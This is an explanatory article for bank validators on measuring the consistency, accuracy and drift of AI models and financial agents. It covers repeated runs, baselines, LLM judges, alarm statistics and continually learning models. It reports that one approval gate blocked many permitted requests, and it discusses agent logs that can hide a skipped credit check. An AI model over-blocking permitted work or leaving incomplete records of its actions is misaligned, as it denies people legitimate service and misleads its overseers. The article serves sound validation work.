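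It is no longer always possible to set the temperature to zero, as the November 2025 researchers recommended for all production systems. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) notes that the reasoning models it tested accept only the default temperature. The paper scored 572 CVs seven times with each model and found that changes to the shortlist reached 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 30% for GPT-6 Luna. This was partly because the models used coarse scores, which left many candidates tied at the cut-off. A lender that asked a model to score applicants out of ten and approved everyone above a fixed mark could have the same problem.

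A bank can judge consistency more reliably by testing the model it intends to use, on its own task and on the server that will run it, than by inferring consistency from the number of parameters.

### The same decision by different routes

An agent may make a dozen searches, lookups and calculations to reach a one-word decision. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) compared agents' final decisions with the steps they took to reach them, using 2,957 stored runs of seven models. The agents worked on invented compliance alerts and invented errors in financial data. For an alert, they could check a sanctions list, fetch the customer's profile and calculate a risk score. For a data error, they could look up reference values and past repairs, test or apply a repair, or pass the case to a human. Each case was run three or eight times.

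On the data errors, one model made the same decision in every run for 84% of cases, but it used the same tools in the same order in every run for only 26%. In one case, where a trade price field contained a negative number, the agent's decision stayed the same while its lookups and its calls to escalate the case varied. On some compliance alerts, the agent used the same tools in the same order but reached different decisions, as in run 4 of the loan example.

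Percentages like these depend on how many times the researcher repeats a case. If an agent has a 95% chance of giving its usual answer on each run, it has an 86% chance (0.95³) of giving that answer in all of three runs, but only a 66% chance (0.95⁸) in all of eight. A bank should therefore not compare one supplier's unanimity over three runs with another's over eight.

*DFAH-Bench* contains newer runs with fuller records. Khatchadourian gave GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 100 cases each and ran every case three times. Of the 600 runs, 570 belonged to cases with complete records. Agreement here means the share of a case's runs that fall into the largest matching group, averaged over the cases:

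| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| The names of the tools, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| The names and the inputs, in order | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Requiring the tools' results to match as well changed nothing, because in this test a tool always returned the same result for the same input. The difference between the last two rows matters in a bank because an agent that looks up the wrong customer's account uses the same tool as one that looks up the right account, and only the input shows the mistake. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) cites the agreement on tool paths as 67–69%, which is the figure for tool names alone.

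Agreement of 95% means the decision changed in more than one case in twenty, because a case still scores above zero when the runs disagree. With three runs, a case scores 100% if all three match, 67% if two match and 33% if none do. If every disagreement was two against one, the decision changed in about 15% of Terra's cases and 17% of Sonnet's. The lowest possible score is 33%, so Sonnet's 45% for names and inputs is close to the minimum.

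Averages can also hide differences that cancel out. For the open model GPT-OSS-20B, agreement on decisions was one point lower than agreement on tool names for compliance alerts, but 1.2 points higher for data errors. On average it was only 0.1 points higher, which on its own suggests that the two varied together. Khatchadourian recommends keeping the results for each case alongside the average.

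Taking different steps from one run to the next isn't necessarily a fault, since an agent can check the sanctions list before or after it reads the customer's profile. No independent expert has judged which of the differences in these studies would matter, and the cases and tools were artificial. In the older runs, when the software could not read an agent's answer, it recorded a default decision without marking it as one, so two unreadable answers could count as agreement. Khatchadourian has dropped a portfolio task that appeared in earlier versions of both papers because its totals and labels were inconsistent.

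### Seven runs of one research agent

Galeone and colleagues tested an agent that answers questions about companies by searching their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They used the untuned agent that comes with the public Vals Finance Agent Benchmark. They gave it the same 18 questions seven times and marked the answers against 149 criteria.

The agent met between 105 and 123 of the criteria, or 70% to 83%. From each run to the next, between 15 and 28 criteria changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. The total score can hide most of these changes. For example, if eight criteria change from fail to pass and seven change from pass to fail, the score rises by only one. On a separate set of nine questions with 90 criteria, three runs met 54, 56 and 61 criteria.

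The amount of variation differed by question. On two of those nine questions the agent met every criterion in all three runs, and on a question about the casino company Caesars Entertainment it met none in any run. A bank that knew which questions gave inconsistent results could send those to a person and let the agent handle the rest, but it would still need to check whether the consistent answers were right.

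Scores vary much less in other financial tests. *QuantEval* (2026) ran three commercial models three times at a temperature of 0.7, and the standard deviation of their scores was below half a percentage point on financial questions and reasoning problems. When the models wrote trading programs, the share that ran varied more, with a standard deviation of up to 2.6 points. An agent probably varies more than a model that only answers a question, because its first search affects which documents it reads next. With only 18 questions, gains and losses also have less chance to cancel out.

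The cost of the agent's seven runs varied by up to 17%, but that gap is between the first run and the second, and the researchers changed the search service between them. The first run used a commercial index of SEC filings, and the other six used the SEC's own search. When the researchers put one run's searches through both services, 40 searches returned results from both, but only 21 of those returned the same set of documents from each. Replacing a tool is a version change, and the criteria also changed between the first two runs, so the 17% may combine the effects of both changes with ordinary output variability.

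A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, marked the answers by voting three times on each criterion. On the nine-question set, which the researchers also used to test modified versions of the agent, the three votes agreed on all but four of 1,080 results. Random variation in the marking therefore explains little of the difference between scores on that set, but the researchers have not checked whether a different model would give the same marks. They work for Alomana, an AI vendor, and describe their paper as a case study of one agent and nine test questions. It is good evidence that a single score can mislead, but the range of 18 criteria is specific to this agent and these questions.

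### Why agreement is not correctness

The agent that failed the Caesars question three times got the same score each time, but not always for the same reason. The researchers' diagnostic software traced the decisive error to a tool's result in two of the runs and to the agent's reasoning in the third. Repeating a task can reveal errors that occur only in some runs, but detecting an error that occurs every time requires someone who knows the right answer.

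One task in *DFAH-Bench* had a rule to escalate any difference of at least $10. Khatchadourian gave a small Granite model a difference of $20 three times, and each time it wrongly returned "investigate" instead of escalating. Its decisions and routes still scored 100% for agreement because they were the same in every run.

An agent can also score well on agreement by treating almost every case alike. In the older runs, Claude Sonnet 4's most common decision was to quarantine the data for 49 of the 50 cases, although Khatchadourian's assigned answers were spread much more evenly over the three options. Its decisions on those cases agreed at a rate of 94.7%, compared with the 100% that a program would have scored by quarantining everything.

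The clearest comparison is between two gates, models that decide whether an agent may carry out a proposed action. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash generates its verdict as text, while Jev, a commercial model, picks a category and returns a probability for each category. Khatchadourian wrote 108 situations with rules that determined the right verdict, and ran each situation through each gate three times. In one group of situations, an agent proposed giving a customer access to a referral offer that ended on 15 September 2025. The right verdict was to allow it on 13 September, block it on 17 September, and ask for review if the current date was missing.

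Jev was the more consistent gate, with 98.7% agreement against 93.1% for DeepSeek, but only 54.5% of its verdicts matched the rules, compared with 82.6% of DeepSeek's. A bank that chose between them by repeatability would therefore have picked the less accurate gate. In 46 situations, Jev gave the same wrong verdict three times, while DeepSeek did so in nine situations.

Jev did better at avoiding the most obvious danger, which is approving forbidden requests. It approved none of 106, while DeepSeek approved two of 103. Jev's errors were mostly blocking permitted requests (40 of 107) and approving requests that lacked necessary evidence (36 of 108). These figures cannot predict how either gate would perform in a bank, because Khatchadourian wrote the situations and no independent person checked the labels. The suppliers may also have returned some stored answers instead of computing new ones,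 which would inflate agreement between runs.

Agreement between routes can also mislead because a validator can compare only the recorded steps. Khatchadourian tested this on 48 runs, in which two small models each handled eight cases three times. When the same tool calls were deleted from all the records of a case, agreement stayed at 100% because every record lacked the same steps. In the loan example, if the logging software never recorded calls to the credit bureau, run 5 would appear to follow the same route as run 1, and the bank would not see that the agent had skipped the check.

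Comparing the records with a list of required tools caught some of the deletions but missed 24 altered records, because the deleted calls were optional and not on the list. Comparing them with a separate log from the software that carried out the calls caught every deletion and raised no false alarms. Khatchadourian made the deletions deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often real records have such gaps. The two logs also came from the same running program, so a fault that removed a call from both would have gone unnoticed. A bank could compare the agent's records with logs from the systems the agent calls, such as the credit bureau's own list of enquiries, but Khatchadourian did not test such an independent log.

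## Setting a performance baseline when scores vary

To tell whether a system has got worse, a bank needs a baseline for its earlier performance. A single score is a poor baseline when scores vary between runs of the same system. The bank therefore needs to test a recorded version of the system repeatedly on a fixed set of cases, and use the average score and the spread between runs as the baseline.

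Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026), an article for bank risk managers, gives an example of such a baseline. A system scores 0.88 on average for faithfulness to its source documents, with a standard deviation of 0.04 over twenty runs, and the bank's threshold is 0.85. The average has a standard error of 0.04/√20, or about 0.009, so the average is clearly above the threshold. But if single runs follow a normal distribution, about 23% of them will score below 0.85 even when the system's performance hasn't changed. A bank that applied the threshold to one run a week would get a false alarm about once a month.

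### Seven scores as a baseline

The seven runs of the financial research agent that Galeone and colleagues tested met 119, 116, 120, 123, 105, 116 and 109 of the 149 criteria. The mean is 115.4, and the standard deviation is

s = √(Σ(x − mean)² / (n − 1)) = √(241.7 / 6) ≈ 6.3

The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 6.3, or about 9. If a bank ran an old and a new version once each and the new one met nine more criteria, that would be weak evidence of an improvement.

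If the bank treated the mean of 115.4 and standard deviation of 6.3 as exact, it would expect 95% of further runs to score between 103 and 128. But seven runs give only rough estimates of both numbers. The usual correction for small samples, based on the t distribution, widens the range to between 99 and 132.

The wider range would have prevented a high score from being mistaken for evidence of improvement. Galeone and colleagues let optimization software rewrite the agent's instructions, and one version met 130 criteria, more than any of the seven baseline runs. That score is outside the narrower range but inside the wider one. In the next two rounds, the software kept those changes and added others, and the scores were 113 and 117. On nine questions the software had not used, the rewritten version did only 1.5 percentage points better than the original over three runs of each (95% confidence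 interval −5.3 to +7.2). The score of 130 probably reflected both luck and instructions that suited the 18 practice questions. Keeping the best of several attempts also makes a lucky score more likely.

### How many runs a comparison takes

Suppose the bank wants to detect a true change of five criteria on the same 18 questions. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real (80% power). Under a normal approximation, each version needs

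n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

runs, where δ is the change to detect. With s² = 40.3 and δ = 5, this gives 25.3, so the bank needs 26 runs of each version. The agent's runs cost $31.71 on average, excluding grading, so 52 runs would cost about $1,650. A change of ten criteria would take only seven runs of each version, or about $440.

These numbers depend on a standard deviation estimated from seven runs. Its 95% confidence interval, again assuming normal scores, is 4.1 to 14.0. At the lower end, the bank would need 11 runs of each version, at a total cost of about $700. At the upper end, it would need 123 runs of each, at about $7,800. The bank should therefore plan on 26 runs of each version at first and recalculate as results come in, but it should not stop as soon as the difference looks significant.

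Larger tests produce steadier scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times in each of twelve configurations on 500 software-repair tasks. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, compared with 4.3 points for the finance agent. At their median of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference between agents takes nine runs of each, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. Scores in eleven of the twelve configurations were compatible with a normal distribution, but ten scores can reveal only a large departure from one.

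### Variation between cases and between runs

Even 26 runs of each version would show only whether the agent had improved on those 18 questions, and customers will ask others, some of them harder. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A bank needs benchmark accuracy to tell whether its system has changed since approval, and generalized accuracy to predict next month's error rate.

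The two have different standard errors. Suppose a test has N cases, each run R times, and each case has its own probability p of a correct answer. If the cases are a random sample from the population, the standard error of the average score as an estimate of generalized accuracy is

standard error = √((B + W/R) / N)

B is the variance of p between cases, so it is large when some cases are much harder than others. W is the average of p(1 − p), the variation between runs of the same case. More runs per case reduce only the error due to W, while more cases reduce the error due to both. For benchmark accuracy the cases are fixed, so B does not contribute and the standard error is √(W / (N × R)).

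Suppose a model reviews fraud alerts. On every run, it gets the same 60% right and the same 10% wrong, and it gets each of the other 30% right half the time. Its average accuracy is 75%, B is 0.1125 and W is 0.075.

| Test | Standard error for new alerts | Standard error for the same alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 400 alerts, one run each | 2.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 400 alerts, five runs each | 1.8 points | 0.6 points |
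| 400 alerts, unlimited runs | 1.7 points | 0 |
| 2,000 alerts, one run each | 1.0 point | 0.6 points |

Running a model once on 2,000 different alerts gives a much better estimate of how it will do on new ones than running it five times on the same 400, even though both produce 2,000 answers.

Five runs of the same 400 alerts are not 2,000 independent results. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 1.0 point, which is too small for estimating performance on new alerts and too large for estimating performance on the same ones. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this error with 16 models, 99 programming problems and five runs of each. The pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes the extreme case, in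 which every rerun gives identical results. The reruns then add no information, but if a test counts them as independent, adding more of them can make any difference look arbitrarily significant.

Zhou and colleagues also found that even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. The models got the same result on all five runs for 80% of the problems, so there was little variation for repetition to average out. These figures come from one set of problems at a temperature of 0.3, and tasks with more borderline cases would benefit more from repetition.

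Repetition can still be worthwhile when new cases are expensive. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per case that gives the smallest standard error for a given budget:

R = √((W / B) × (cost of a new case / cost of a run))

If an expert charges $100 to prepare and label a fraud alert and a run costs $1, the formula gives about eight runs for the model above. Using five would make the standard error less than 1% larger, but using one would make it 20% larger. Each case needs at least two runs whatever the formula gives, because a single run cannot separate W from B.

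Cases can also be related. If an agent opens the wrong year's filing, it may fail every criterion on that question. If the 149 criteria passed and failed independently, the standard deviation between runs would be at most about 5.1 criteria, but the observed value was 6.3. Seven runs are too few to prove that the criteria are correlated, but a validator should assume that they are and use the question as the unit of analysis. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. In a bank, alerts about the same customer or loans from the same broker would need the same treatment.

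### Comparing two versions

Repeated runs are more useful when a validator tests two versions of a model on the same cases and subtracts one result from the other, case by case. A case that is hard for the old version is usually hard for the new one, so subtracting cancels much of the variation between cases but leaves the variation between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models this way and found that variation between runs usually made up most of the remaining variation. On a test of 164 programming problems, two models typically had to differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to show a significant difference. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduced it to between 2 and 4.

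This is consistent with the findings of Zhou and colleagues, who estimated how well each model would do on new problems. A bank should spend its money mainly on more cases if it is estimating an error rate, but it may gain more from repeating the cases it has if it is comparing two similar versions.

Miller gives a formula for the number of cases a paired comparison needs:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D + W₁/R₁ + W₂/R₂) / δ²

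D is the variance, across cases, of the difference between the two versions' success probabilities. W₁ and W₂ are each version's variation between runs, and R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of runs per case. In his example, with D = 1/9 and both W values at 1/6, a test of 198 cases can detect a difference as small as 13.2 percentage points with one run per case and 7.5 with ten.

Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for these measures. Miller considers yes-or-no questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always answers a question correctly if that chance was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise. W falls from 1/6 to zero, but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total stays the same and more runs can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change performance. One agent that Bjarnason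 and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero, so a baseline at zero would not have described the agent at its normal setting.

An average also does not show how many cases the system handles reliably. Another of their agents solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. A bank normally gives each customer one attempt, so its baseline should include the share of cases the system gets right every time.

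### False alarms across thousands of measures

Once the baseline is set, the bank compares new results with it, often for many products, regions and customer groups at once. If it tracks 10,000 measures and tests each one daily at the 1% level, about 100 tests will raise an alarm every day even if nothing has changed. At 15 minutes per alarm, investigating them would take 25 hours of staff time a day.

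The bank could demand far stronger evidence from each test by dividing the 1% level by 10,000. This would keep the chance of any false alarm on a given day below 1%, but a measure would then raise an alarm only if its p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing has changed) were below one in a million. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that such a strict threshold also suppresses genuine anomalies.

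A compromise is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Benjamini and Hochberg published the standard method in 1995. For 10,000 measures and a target of 10%, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 1 × 0.10/10,000, the next with 2 × 0.10/10,000, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is no larger than its limit, and raise an alarm for it and every measure above it.

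If the 30th p-value is 0.0003, it just meets its limit of 30 × 0.10/10,000. If no later p-value meets its own limit, the bank investigates 30 measures and can expect about three of those alarms to be false. On a day when nothing has changed, the chance of any alarm is at most 10%.

The guarantee holds on average over many days, and this form of the method assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. A bank's measures overlap because one customer may count towards a product, a region and an age group. The method also needs all of the day's p-values before it can sort them. Online versions, such as those in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021), handle tests that arrive one at a time.

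### Checking every day

False alarms also accumulate when a bank tests one measure repeatedly. If the bank runs a test at the 1% level on new data each day, it has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm in 250 working days (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰). Repeatedly testing a growing sample causes a similar problem. An ordinary test assumes that the bank fixed the sample size in advance, and *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) points out that looking at the results early invalidates the test.

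In *Who Drifted* (2026), a common monitoring method, which repeats an ordinary test on the most recent results after every observation, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A sequential test, which is designed for continuous checking, raised false alarms on 3% and still detected between 83% and 100% of the changes the researchers introduced.

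Many sequential tests use e-values, which are never negative and have an expected value of at most 1 if nothing has changed. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes how to multiply successive e-values together and raise an alarm when the product reaches 1/α. If nothing has changed, the probability that the product ever reaches that level is at most α, however often the bank checks.

Suppose a system's normal error rate is 5% and the bank wants to detect a rise to 10%. The bank starts with a total of 1 and checks cases one by one. After an error it multiplies the total by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and after a correct answer by 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.947. At a 5% error rate, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the total does not grow on average. With α at 1%, the alarm level is 100. If the error rate has risen to 10%, the total will take roughly 230 cases on average to reach that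 level.

E-values also help when measures overlap. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* explains that the average of several e-values is a valid e-value even when they depend on each other, so the bank can combine its measures without a further correction.

The guarantee holds only if, when nothing has changed, the data meet the test's assumptions. In the example, the errors must not cluster and the true normal rate must be 5%. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed data from real forecasting systems through sequential detectors, which raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper recommends publishing the number of alarms on clean data alongside any such guarantee. A bank can get this number by running its detector on a past period it has already investigated and found normal. How often to monitor remains an open question,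 according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers.

### Rare, severe errors

A system can meet its baseline on average and still make an occasional disastrous mistake. If a test of n independent cases finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate p at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance:

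(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A test of 300 cases with no failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%, or 1,000 failures in 100,000 decisions. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the bank needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure among them would raise the upper bound on the rate to about 4.7 in 30,000.

The trials have to be independent. If the bank runs 100 cases 300 times each, it gets 30,000 answers about only 100 cases. If it finds no failures, it has good evidence about those 100, but the system could still usually fail on up to about 3% of all cases.

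Severity matters as well as frequency. An agent that makes a $10 error in 2% of payments loses an average of 20 cents per payment. One that misdirects $1 million in one payment out of 10,000 loses an average of $100 per payment, but a test of 300 payments has only a 3% chance of including such an error. Informa Connect recommends reporting worst-case outcomes and severity-weighted failure rates. Its example is a set of twenty generated narratives, one of which omits a required counterparty. Since random testing is unlikely to find rare, severe errors, a bank also needs test cases designed to provoke them and limits on what the system can do without approval.

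### Outcomes that arrive late

Loan defaults can take a year to appear, and chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a card payment after the cardholder disputes it, can arrive weeks or months after the payment. A recent period therefore looks better than it will once all its defaults and chargebacks have been recorded.

Suppose 60% of a month's chargebacks normally arrive within 30 days. If the bank has received 90 chargebacks for last month's payments by day 30, it should expect a final total of about 150. Comparing the 90 with an earlier month's final total of 150 would suggest that fraud had fallen by 40%, when it had probably not changed. The bank should compare months at the same age, in this case 30 days. The comparison will still mislead if customers start disputing payments sooner or later than before.

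A bank can also use early signs of trouble. If 0.4% of earlier loans had missed a payment within three months, the bank would expect 40 such loans in a new group of 10,000. Seventy such loans would justify an investigation long before the first defaults. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) studies this kind of proxy monitoring, in which a bank tracks substitute measures until the true outcomes arrive. Its evaluation used fixed thresholds, so it does not show how well a sequential version would work. A proxy is useful only while it predicts the outcome, so the bank has to check it against each group of loans whose results are complete.

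When defaults do arrive, a recession can make a good scorecard look faulty by raising every borrower's risk. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) proposes a sequential test that takes the number of defaults each month as given and checks whether the scores correctly predicted which loans would default. The test would not flag a recession that doubled every borrower's odds of default, but it would flag a scorecard that could no longer separate good borrowers from bad. The bank needs a separate check on the number of defaults, which affects its losses and capital.

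### Tasks without a single right answer

Some tasks, such as summarizing a customer's complaint, have no later outcome to check against and no single correct text. Instead of comparing texts, the bank can write yes-or-no criteria for each case, requiring the summary to name the product, the disputed amount and the remedy the customer wants, and not to add any facts. The bank can then set a baseline for the share of criteria that the system meets.

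Experts will still disagree about some criteria. If two experienced complaint handlers agree on 85% of cases, a system that agrees with one of them on 85% is not necessarily worse than a human. The bank should measure how often its experts agree before it sets a pass mark. Informa Connect notes that a summary can be faithful to a document that is wrong, so the bank also needs to check the source documents.

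### Graders that are themselves models

Experts cannot mark thousands of summaries, so banks and researchers often use another language model, called a judge, whose marks can also vary. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran the same test of 95 tool-using tasks 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Both the agent and the judge could vary, and the judge wrote new marking points for each run, so these scores alone cannot show how much of the spread came from the agent and how much from the judge. A bank can measure the judge's variation by storing one run's answers and having the judge mark them several times, because the answers stay the same.

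Repeated marking does not correct a judge's bias. Suppose experts check a judge and find that it passes 95% of good summaries and 20% of bad ones. If the true share of good summaries is q, the judge's pass rate will be

pass rate = 0.95 × q + 0.20 × (1 − q)

If the true share falls from 90% to 70%, the pass rate falls only from 87.5% to 72.5%, so the judge understates the decline. The bank can reverse the formula to estimate the true share:

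q = (pass rate − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20)

But the correction depends on how well the bank knows the judge's error rates. If the 20% was estimated from 100 bad summaries, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 29%. A pass rate of 72.5% could then mean that 66% to 73% of summaries are good, before allowing for the other sources of error.

The judge may also change. If a supplier's update makes it pass 40% of bad summaries instead of 20%, a system whose true share of good summaries has fallen from 90% to 70% will still have a pass rate of 78.5%. Informa Connect treats a change of judge as a reason to revalidate, and recommends that a bank keep a separate validation file for the judge. A bank can check for changes by storing a set of answers that experts have marked and having the judge mark them again at regular intervals. The stored answers stay the same, so if the judge's marks on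 them shift by more than their usual variation, the judge has changed.

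## Validating a model that keeps changing

A baseline describes one version of a system. If the bank retrains its model every night, or a supplier replaces the model without saying so, the baseline soon describes a version that is no longer in use. Validators can then test every new version, the procedure that produces the versions, or both. The right balance depends on how the system changes.

### How models change, and how often

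A frozen model keeps the same parameters until the bank replaces it. Under scheduled retraining, the bank refits the model on a new batch of data at set times, such as every night or every quarter. In online learning, software adjusts the parameters after each new observation or small group of observations, usually without revisiting older ones.

A system built on a frozen model can still change its behavior. An agent may save notes on past cases and read them later. Somebody may edit its prompt or the documents it searches, or the supplier may replace the model without changing its name. If a bank raises the refund limit in a policy document from $50 to $100, an agent that reads the document may start approving larger refunds the same day. These changes can be more abrupt than those from training, because one training step normally moves each parameter slightly, while a single saved note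 such as "refund anyone who mentions the ombudsman" can affect every later complaint.

There is little public evidence on how common each kind is in finance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, reviewed selected banks in mid-2024. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), its report on the review, describes how some banks had set up automatic updating for uses such as fraud detection, because scammers keep changing their behavior to avoid being caught. The report calls such models "dynamic AI" but does not include the number of such models. Its example of a permitted automatic change is retraining on more recent data, which seems closer to frequent scheduled retraining than to learning from each payment.

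Online learning in the strict sense is probably rare in banks, judging partly by the models they use. MAS found that banks commonly use decision-tree models such as XGBoost to detect fraud and money laundering. Each tree in such a model corrects the errors of the trees before it, so developers usually fit the whole series to a batch of data. However, MAS reviewed only selected banks in one country, so its findings can't settle whether online learning is rare.

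Changes made by suppliers are probably more common, at least for language models. The banks in the review mostly used generative models that outside companies had already trained. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for banks and asset managers in Asia, told MAS that its members were concerned about "frequent, unnotified changes" to third-party AI products. It gave no figures and was arguing for lighter notification duties, but its members have to deal with these changes.

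### Why a validation report describes one point on a path

Online learning usually follows a simple rule:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

The gradient measures how the model's error on the new data would change if each parameter rose slightly. Subtracting it moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error, and the step size sets how far they move.

Suppose a fraud model computes a score s = b + w × x, where x is 1 for a foreign payment and 0 for a domestic one, and turns it into a probability of fraud:

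p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

At approval, b is −4 and w is 1. A foreign payment has a score of −3 and a fraud probability of 4.7%, while a domestic payment has a fraud probability of 1.8%. With the usual measure of error for such models, the gradient for b is p − y and the gradient for w is (p − y) × x, where y is 1 for a fraudulent payment and 0 for a legitimate one.

A foreign payment now turns out to be fraudulent. Its p − y is 0.047 − 1 = −0.953, so with a step size of 0.1 both parameters rise by 0.095. The next foreign payment gets a probability of 5.7%. The probability for domestic payments also rises, to 2.0%, although the bank has learned nothing new about them, because the two kinds of payment share the parameter b. After five foreign frauds in a row, the probability for foreign payments reaches 11.2%, so if the bank blocks payments above 10%, it blocks every foreign payment.

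Validators who tested the model at approval would have correctly reported that it let foreign payments through. They could not have predicted its parameters a week later, because those depend on which payments arrive and in what order. With a step size of 0.001, it would take about 430 foreign frauds in a row to reach 10%, so the report would stay accurate for longer. But the model would also respond more slowly to a real wave of foreign fraud, and responding to such changes is the reason for letting it learn.

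### Forgetting old cases

The update rule reduces the error on new data but does not account for old data. Suppose another version of this model has learned from a wave of fake invoices and estimates a 27% probability of fraud for a payment to a new payee. The wave ends, and the next 100 payments to new payees are legitimate. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate drops to about 5%. That may be reasonable while the fraud has stopped, but if the fraudsters return with the same trick, the bank will let their first payments through.

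Neural networks can also lose abilities that have little to do with the new data. A network uses the same weights for many kinds of cases, so adjusting them for one kind can make its answers worse on another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Scheduled retraining can have a similar effect. A lender that always fits its scorecard to the last five years of loans will drop its recession loans once the recession is more than five years old. The new scorecard may be more accurate on this year's borrowers. Tests on recent loans will not reveal any loss of accuracy in recessions, because those loans include no recession.

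A bank can reduce forgetting by mixing some old cases into each batch of training data. It can detect forgetting by testing every new version of the model on a library of important old cases, such as past fraud schemes and loans from bad years. The bank has to decide which old patterns still matter, since a model that must catch every fraud of the past decade will also block more legitimate payments.

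### Learning only from approved applicants

A lender never sees how the applicants it refused would have repaid, which researchers call the selective labels problem. If a model keeps learning, its current decisions determine which data later versions can learn from.

Suppose a bank lends to any group whose estimated default rate is below 5%. Self-employed applicants default at a rate of 4%, but after a few unlucky early loans the model estimates 6%. The bank refuses them all, gets no further data on them and never discovers the mistake. If the model had instead estimated 4% for a group that defaults at 6%, the bank would have made the loans, counted the defaults and raised the estimate. Retraining therefore corrects underestimates of default risk more easily than overestimates.

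The data can also mislead when staff use information that the model lacks. Imagine 1,000 applicants with identical records, half of whom have savings that appear nowhere in the data. Those with savings default at 2% and the others at 10%, for an average of 6%. Loan officers ask about savings and approve only the applicants who have them. Retrained on these loans, the model estimates a 2% default rate for all applicants with these records. If the bank then relies on the model alone and approves all 1,000, it will expect 20 defaults and get about 60.

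The most reliable remedy is to approve a random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse. If the bank lends to 1,000 self-employed applicants and 40 default, the 95% confidence interval for their default rate runs from 3.0% to 5.4%, which excludes the model's estimate of 6%. At a loss of $3,000 each, the 40 defaults would cost $120,000, before counting the interest earned on the other loans. Credit-bureau data on how refused applicants repaid other lenders costs less, but applicants who found another lender may be better risks than those who didn't.

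Fraud models have the same problem, since a bank that blocks a payment often never learns whether it was honest.

### How a test set wears out

A bank that updates a model often will be tempted to reuse the same test cases for each update. The first result is a fair estimate of performance, but later results become less reliable as the bank uses them to choose between versions.

Suppose the bank has 1,000 test cases, and its model gets 80% of similar cases right in the long run. The standard error of a test score is then about 1.3 percentage points. Developers try 100 updates, none of which makes the model better or worse, and keep the one with the highest score. If the versions make independent errors, that score will be about 83.2% on average. The apparent gain of three points is due to chance and will disappear on new cases.

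Consecutive versions of one model share most of their errors, so the exaggeration will usually be smaller than that. The bank can measure it only with cases that played no part in earlier decisions, not by rerunning the same 1,000.

Each new case can test a continuously learning model before it becomes training data. The bank scores the case with the current version, records the prediction and only then lets the model learn from the outcome. This works well for fraud that customers report within days but poorly for loans, where the outcome is known only a year later. The bank can also set aside a second test set and use it only for occasional full reviews. Giving developers a pass or a fail instead of an exact score also helps, because it reveals less about the particular cases in the test.

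### Approval creep

Repeated approvals can also let a model get steadily worse. Suppose the bank allows each new version to be at most one percentage point less accurate than the version it replaces. If the original model is right 90% of the time and each update loses a full point, the tenth update will be right only 80% of the time, even though every update passed the check. A model that updates nightly could lose those ten points in ten nights. Drug trials have a corresponding problem, which medical researchers call biocreep, when each new drug need only be almost as good as the last.

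Small losses can still accumulate under the stricter-sounding rule that no update may be significantly worse than the last. If the bank tests each version on a separate set of 1,000 cases, the difference between two scores near 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a real loss of one point will usually go undetected. The bank would easily notice the total loss of ten points if it compared the tenth version with the original, because that loss is more than six standard errors.

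The remedy is to measure every update against a fixed reference. If no version may score more than one point below the original 90%, the second update, which scores 88%, fails.

The bank should keep the original model as the reference, not just its old score. It can then run the original and the candidate on the same new cases, which avoids overfitting to a reused test set and allows for changes in how difficult the cases are. But if drift in the data has lowered the original's accuracy to 70%, a candidate that scores 71% will beat it and may still be too poor to use. The bank therefore also needs a minimum standard, based on how much error it can tolerate. It should apply both the comparison and the minimum standard to important groups of customers separately, since an update can gain two points of accuracy on salaried applicants while losing five on the self-employed.

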